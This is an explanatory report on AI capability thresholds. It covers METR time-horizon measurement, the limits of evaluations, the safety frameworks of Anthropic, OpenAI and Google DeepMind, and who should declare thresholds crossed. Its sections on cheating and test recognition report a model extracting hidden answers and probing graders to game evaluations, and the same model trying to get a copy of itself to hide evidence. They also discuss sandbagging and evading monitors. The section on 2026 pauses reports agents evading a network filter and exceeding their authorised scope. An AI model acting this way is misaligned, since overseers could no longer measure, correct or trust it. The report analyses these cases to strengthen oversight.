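Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a government had set a threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

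In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to score such work, which takes longer than an automatic check and leaves more room for disagreement. Even with the new tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

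The human completion times used for comparison are uncertain too. Sometimes only a few people have tried a task, and when nobody has completed it, METR estimates how long it would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, recalculates the results to allow for this uncertainty. If the human times are wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, a model's time horizon could be 2.3 times higher or lower. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator could therefore use the trend to predict roughly when models will reach a threshold, but one model's score is weak evidence that it has crossed it.

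Other measures produce very different results. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them.

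Some critics think the time horizon measures the wrong thing. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks were contrived: a computer could score all of them, none involved working with other agents, and mistakes had little consequence in most of them. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. If he is right, an alarm based on the charts would come too early. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less and is where METR found the acceleration.

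### Models that cheat or recognise a test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

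| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but had to rely on the long-term trend and scores that OpenAI supplied.

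How evaluators should count cheating depends on the threshold. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research, so evaluators testing for an automated research threshold should count the attempt as a failure. For a hacking threshold, breaking into the scoring system is itself evidence of the dangerous skill.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people. Those models are more than a year old, and the newer GPT-6 Astra often writes that its surroundings may be simulated.

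Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. If its successor would misbehave just as often in real situations but recognised 99% of tests, the figure would fall to 0.1%, and the developer might mistakenly report a tenfold improvement in safety.

For this reason, METR said it could become more worried if OpenAI's future models showed far fewer faults than Sol. Sol's faults were easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. But OpenAI had also reported that Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model showed fewer faults, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to evade the monitors, and METR thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the company's internal systems.

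Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by replaying real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. This is much less useful for rare situations, such as a chance to seize control of a data centre, because there are few real examples to replay. A model that deliberately fails capability tests may be easier to expose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good answers often restored the hidden ability. A model trying to hide its ability might resist such training better than these did.

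### Abilities found after release

Users can find abilities that the developer's tests missed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for one of OpenAI's models. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. If a threshold had been set at 50%, the same model would have crossed it after its release, when someone first tried that prompt.

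Criminals also experiment with AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month. Later that year, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying operation. In both cases, real attacks showed what AI could do for its users.

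A test result should therefore expire. Developers could repeat the tests whenever a new tool or prompting method makes models much better, and tighten the safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. They can tighten safeguards only for models on their own servers, since nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Measures that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. METR's time horizon is at risk of this. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest score, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is ending. A company that trains its models on tasks like METR's could raise their scores faster than their general ability.

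A safety threshold gives a company whose model is close to it a reason to want a low score. Suppose the limit is 50% on some benchmark, and a model scores 54% with the best tools and 46% with ordinary ones. The company could truthfully report 46% and avoid the extra safeguards. Outside testers could prevent this by keeping some tasks secret and choosing the tools and the number of attempts themselves. Using several different measures would also help, because a company would find it harder to manipulate them all.

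### How early the alarm must sound

Testing takes place at intervals, and people need time to respond to the results. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level just after a test, so nobody finds out until the next one. The alarm has to be low enough to allow for growth during the whole delay:

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time between tests + response time) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a capability doubles every four months, tests are run every six months, and responding to a result takes two months. Up to eight months can then pass between crossing a threshold and acting on it, enough time for the capability to grow fourfold. The warning threshold must therefore be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the warning threshold should be 40 hours. In the spring of 2026, METR's tasks could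 not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they could not reliably show when a model had reached 40.

| Change to the example | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| None | 40 hours |
| Tests come every month | 95 hours |
| The score may be too low by a factor of 2.3 | 17 hours |
| AI speeds up research, so the capability doubles every two months | 10 hours |

Frequent testing is valuable because it lets developers go much further before the alarm sounds. The last row is the most worrying because a margin that was adequate when someone chose it becomes too small if progress accelerates, as it would with recursive self-improvement. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close, and a calculation like this also requires numbers.

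In 2026, the delay was far longer than eight months. METR's November 2026 study dates Anthropic's acceleration to around October 2025, about 13 months earlier. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the public evidence and found it "too early to tell". An ability that doubles every four months grows about ninefold in 13 months.

Secrecy caused part of the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included three internal models. This problem may grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected the strongest research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Their most common reason was that releasing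 such a system would help competitors.

A company can also avoid the delay by acting on a forecast. Zinner reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for faster research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had said in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it observes.

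This rule is sensible for a danger that grows quickly, because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR leave such forecasts out of its public report.

### False alarms and missed alarms

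An early alarm will often sound for safe models. Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for dangerous and safe models alike. Out of 1,000 models, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
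| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, but an alarm still raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 32%. That is a very good reason to stop until someone has checked, even though the company could truthfully say that each alarm is probably false.

A second test with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. After two alarms, the chance that the model is dangerous is 81%. After one alarm and one reassuring result, it is 5%, the same as before any testing. One reassuring result should therefore not be enough to cancel an alarm.

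The rule for combining the tests makes a large difference:

| Rule | Dangerous models that go ahead, out of 50 | Safe models stopped, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after an alarm from a single test | 5 | 95 |
| Stop only if both tests give an alarm | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Stop if either test gives an alarm | 0.5 | 180.5 |

Requiring a second test to confirm an alarm before acting keeps most safe models from being stopped, but it lets through almost twice as many dangerous ones as a single test would. That may be acceptable if the harm can be repaired. For existential threats, it makes more sense to stop after any alarm and then investigate quickly, so that the developer of a safe model loses weeks rather than years.

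Five of the 860 cleared models, or about 0.6%, are still dangerous. If companies released 100 cleared models, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 44%. If dangerous models could recognise the test and passed it half the time, about 2.8% of cleared models would be dangerous. A second test would add little if the dangerous models recognised it too.

Given these numbers, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, a single alarm would never be enough, because it is right only 32% of the time. If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, one passed test would not be enough, because the remaining 0.6% chance of an existential catastrophe is far too high.

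Anthropic's reports illustrate both problems. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered very weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. A poorly supported safety claim may still be true, so this criticism matters only if the developer has to prove its case. METR later concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. With this much doubt, the stronger safeguards would already apply if the company had to rule out a crossing, but not if a crossing had to be proved first. OpenAI followed the stricter rule in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a critical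 level of hacking ability.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

Better tests would not help if people refused to act on the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no agreed warning sign would come before AI reached roughly human-level ability in most fields. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only 10% did. People didn't want to look panicky, so they checked how others were reacting and saw them looking calm.

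Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. Smoke is also evidence of a fire, but it doesn't have this effect. He thought AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but no signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Researchers judge how far off a goal is by how hard it seems with their current tools, so it may seem distant until someone finds the right one. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who waits for an unmistakable sign will probably wait until it is too late.

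His examples show that experts can be wrong, but he chose them from cases in which success came sooner than expected. Other inventions, including some in AI, took much longer than experts expected. His argument about embarrassment is stronger because it applies even when the evidence is good.

### Looking for early warning signs

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for finding warning signs in advance. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground because toxic gas affected the birds before it affected people. To use the method, experts choose an outcome to watch for, list the milestones that might lead to it, and draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary because reaching it would make several others possible.

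For automated AI research, such a map might include choosing a promising question, designing an experiment, running it and noticing that a result is wrong. If the experts decide that noticing wrong results would make the other three much easier to automate, testers should watch that skill closely, even if it seems unimpressive by itself. METR's new task of designing useful AI tests is another possible canary, because models have so far failed at it completely and success would be easy to recognise.

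This partly answers Yudkowsky. Experts only have to agree on what would bring advanced AI closer, not on when it will arrive, and they can commit to the warning signs before anyone has a stake in explaining them away. Cremer and Whittlestone also want people affected by AI to take part, so that a warning starts a public decision rather than a discussion among specialists. But AI might reach the outcome by a route that nobody mapped. Someone also has to test for each canary, and as with any other test, a model can cheat or recognise that it is being tested.

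### Whether 2026 was the alarm

The events of 2026 are the best test so far of Yudkowsky's prediction. Hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without anyone asking them to, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, probably mainly because of AI. The finding surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, the lead author of the password experiment, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% that year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further away changed their minds.

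People also said publicly that they were worried. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had already asked for help in preparing a slowdown, and when Dario Amodei called for one in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. By the autumn of 2026, many of the people closest to the technology were no longer held back by the fear of looking foolish, which Yudkowsky's argument implies would keep them quiet.

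But Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Donald Trump rejected the call, according to The Indian Express. Naam read the year's data as evidence that superintelligence was further away than forecasters thought. People could also treat the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure. So the events of 2026 alarmed many AI researchers, but they did not produce the common understanding that Yudkowsky thought a real alarm would create. Nobody with the power to order a general slowdown had said beforehand which events would lead them to do so, and each could decide afterwards that what had happened was not serious enough.

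## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Unlike governments, the leading AI companies wrote down in advance what would make them stop. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier AI and set the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. According to the UK government, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

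By December 2025, twelve companies had kept their promise to publish a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others that had made the commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The commitments let each company decide which risks were intolerable, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different thresholds.

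### Three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
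| Thresholds | Four, described in words | High and Critical for each threat | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts |
| Required response | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; a delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards, many of them listed as options |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an oversight trust | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse them | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
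| Who can change the rules | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust | Company leaders, advised by the same group and overseen by the board | The same unnamed bodies review changes |

The hacking thresholds show how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. Jackson and colleagues report that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model reaches Google's threshold if it helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Neither company specifies how many systems or how much harm. Magic, a much smaller AI company, has a more specific threshold, which includes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

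None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, although its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests in 2026. The company deals with hacking in a separate compliance document. Under Google's framework, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning in 2025 by crossing the alert level for help with cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*.

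All three companies leave the decision to people responsible for the company's success. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic gives its staff some ability to object, since at least 200 employees see the full risk report and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

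### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each one. A company got 0% for a practice it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

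The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Important criteria count for more within a group, but the four groups count equally. OpenAI's overall score is therefore the average of its four group scores:

(32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 ≈ 33%

| | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
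| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal without inventing new practices, especially in governance, where other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Analysing risks is harder, and even the best existing practices combined score only 39%.

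The companies scored worst on existential threats. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's reports. Companies did better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%.

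The scores are low partly because the companies were held to the standard of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well for having them. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. These limitations don't account for the vagueness of the companies' promises, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

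The wording also has legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threat of a fine makes firm promises more credible but gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The pledge still left some room for judgement. Under the May 2025 version, if the company could not put required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

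Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, explaining that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Without clear evidence, the company had little chance of persuading governments and competitors to act.

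The company also doubted that it could meet its future requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security able to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". It could have made the requirements easy to meet by defining them loosely, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to delay development or release in two situations:

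- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can, unless it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must then match their protection, and delay until it does.

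A single careless competitor close behind would release Anthropic from both commitments, and the danger could be especially high in that situation. An April revision added that Anthropic may pause in other cases, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but this leaves the choice to the company.

The rewrite was discretionary. No incident forced it, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

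In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The policy's planned response includes ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, alignment tests and an outside review of the risk report, but not an automatic stop. The delay commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. Because the company based its announcement on models it expected to build, it may not have considered any existing model highly capable.

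### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's thresholds had a clearer effect. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as reaching its High threshold for hacking, which it said was a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher Critical threshold. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model for hacking.

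Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI restricted Astra because of a written threshold, before it was sure the model had crossed that threshold. This is the best evidence that company thresholds can work. The Hugging Face attack probably influenced the decision too, since OpenAI had discovered its own agents' part in the attack less than three weeks before the August announcement.

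Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework described security measures for High models in detail but not for Critical ones. When the company reached the Critical level, it had to judge for itself whether its safeguards were good enough to release the model. Limiting what customers can ask for does little to stop a model from hacking on its own initiative inside OpenAI. The stricter internal controls address that danger, but outsiders can't easily check them.

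### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic and on reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for upcoming releases, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Incident: the Hugging Face attack |
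| August | Anthropic | Hacking tests by outside organisations, and for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Incident: its models' break-ins at three organisations |
| Late September | OpenAI | All training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Incident: an agent in training evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Discretion: in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

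The causes of the pauses are partly a matter of interpretation. In August, OpenAI was also dealing with Astra's possible Critical rating, so its threshold may have contributed to the first pause. The Associated Press linked the September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, rather than to the agent that contacted a chatbot.

The pauses show that companies will sometimes interrupt valuable work when something goes wrong. They also show a gap in the frameworks. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, but an agent doesn't need extraordinary abilities to contact a chatbot without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, which a more capable model might do less often or more dangerously. A threshold for behaviour could, for example, require a company to stop a training run after any unauthorised contact with an outside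 system.

OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not have to satisfy anyone else. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was also voluntary. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Learning from evidence or avoiding limits?

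Companies have good reasons to revise some thresholds. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint for more testing because it had concluded that the abilities described did not justify those safeguards. It also doubled the time allowed between full evaluations to six months, saying that frequent deadlines had kept its teams from improving the tests.

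Competition is a more disputed reason. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose Anthropic's work carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year and a careless rival's carries 5%, for a combined risk of about 6%. If Anthropic stops, the total risk falls unless its absence raises the rival's risk by about a percentage point. That could happen if the rival no longer had safety research to copy or felt less pressure to match Anthropic's standards. The argument therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic makes other developers, which nobody has measured.

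If every company reasons this way, they can all end up lowering their standards. For instance, Meta's framework commits it to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. Once one company releases a model with a dangerous ability, later models with the same ability no longer meet the "uniquely enable" condition. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to say when the total risk is high, even if its own share is small.

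Critics reply that companies change their limits when the limits start to constrain them. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* makes the broadest claim, that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. Stelling and colleagues document changes at only two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the assessment. Some of these changes weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

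xAI is the most damaging example. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. The final framework also replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards.

Anthropic explains its changes much better, but their timing is also open to criticism. In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks in question.

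In July 2026, Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold, which requires AI progress to double in speed. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by the computation that would have produced the same gain, doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The revision dealt with cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress would not have accelerated.

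That definition is reasonable for detecting runaway progress, but it would miss a dangerous build-up if the chip shortage then ended and progress suddenly doubled. The revision also took effect only a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later thought had plausibly crossed the threshold. But the revision did not let Anthropic avoid the threshold for long, since the company declared in November that it had met it.

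The policy advocate Nathan Calvin cites the February rewrite as one reason to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, because it dropped promises to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei answered Calvin's broader criticism by listing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Claude Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the sacrifices were substantial. They show that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but they don't let outsiders predict when it will do so again. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns of conflicts of interest in setting and evaluating thresholds.

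Anthropic has had some success with public goals that are not binding. In February 2026, it set a target of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this target in October, almost three months early. But the engineering work this required also helps the business, whereas keeping a promise to stop would mean giving up revenue and perhaps the company's lead. Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would keep such a promise.

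Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, before it was tested, and announced less than nine months later that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the old rules, it would have had to stop unless it had adequate safeguards for that level of ability, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic can say that it foresaw this problem and was honest about a promise it might not be able to keep, while its critics can say that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep.

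## Who should set thresholds and declare them crossed

For automated research, Anthropic chose how much danger to accept, wrote the threshold, announced that the threshold had been met and decided what to do next. Outsiders took part only in the measurement, with METR making its own estimate. A company that does all of this can act quickly and knows its own models best, but it is judging its own work. These jobs could instead be split among several bodies.

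### Five separate jobs

Someone has to:

1. choose how much risk is tolerable
2. turn that choice into a threshold that people can test
3. measure whether a model has reached it
4. declare the threshold crossed
5. order the response

Britain already gives similar jobs in monetary policy to separate institutions. The government sets an inflation target of 2%, the Office for National Statistics measures inflation, and the Bank of England sets interest rates. The Bank therefore can't meet its target by changing the target or the statistics. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter.

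Choosing a tolerable risk is a value judgement, so expertise alone can't settle it. Turning that risk into a threshold is more technical, but whoever does it can end up allowing more risk than was chosen. In the earlier example, a government tolerated a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and expected 1,000 people a year to attempt a mass attack. If the officials writing the threshold assumed only 100 attempts, they would let AI add ten times as much to each attacker's chance of success. The real risk could then be ten times what the government had accepted, so officials should publish such assumptions.

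Measuring and declaring are separate jobs because a measurement rarely settles whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold was two. Anthropic had crossed it if only the top of the range has to be above two, but not if the whole range does. Anyone who chooses between these rules after seeing the estimate is also deciding whether the threshold was crossed.

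Dividing the jobs slows the response. If measuring takes 11 weeks, as it did in METR's study, and the declaration and the order take four weeks each, the response comes 19 weeks after measuring begins. A capability that doubles every four months would have more than doubled by then. Governments can do the first two jobs in advance, but the last three need deadlines.

The main candidates have very different strengths:

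| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Best | Worst | Little | Hours or days | Their own models |
| National governments | Patchy | Mixed, since they want growth and military power | Strong if elected | Slow to pass laws, fast to give orders | Their own territory and market |
| Technical institutes | Good if they have access | Good if ministers can't punish them | Comes from the government | Days or weeks | Models that companies show them |
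| Licensed auditors | Good if they have access | Depends on who pays and chooses them | Little | Weeks | The companies they audit |
| International bodies | Depends on their members | No single country controls them | Broad but indirect | Usually years | Potentially worldwide |
| Citizens' panels | Little at first | High | Strong on questions of value | Months | Advice only |

### What experts preferred

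In the autumn of 2024, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and 166 took part. They answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 people answered the question of who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
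| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts firmly rejected leaving the task to companies, even temporarily. They objected much less to leaving it to governments alone, with a response about halfway between neutral and "somewhat disagree". They were neutral about governments setting outer limits and companies setting their own thresholds within them. The question treated choosing a tolerable risk and writing a technical threshold as one task, so someone who opposed governments acting alone may have objected only to officials writing the technical details.

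The experts preferred accredited outside organisations (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. They gave weaker support to outside auditors who might have no accreditation (0.46). They agreed that companies should tell the public when they exceed a threshold (0.81).

Private-sector respondents differed from the others on some points, but none of the differences Schuett and colleagues highlight concerns who should set thresholds. Private-sector respondents only weakly supported requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5), while the others clearly supported it (1.33). They also leaned slightly against using training computation to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), which the others favoured (0.79).

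These comparisons probably rest on only about 45 people, because all the published averages could come from 12 private-sector and 33 other respondents. For example, −2 ÷ 12 is −0.17 and 26 ÷ 33 is 0.79. In groups this small, a few different answers could noticeably change the result.

The wider sample also has limits. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. People who already sit on expert panels may be more inclined to recommend such panels. Almost half of those who gave their location lived in the United States or Britain. The questionnaire did not include a question on whether thresholds are a good tool, and respondents answered it almost two years before the Hugging Face attack.

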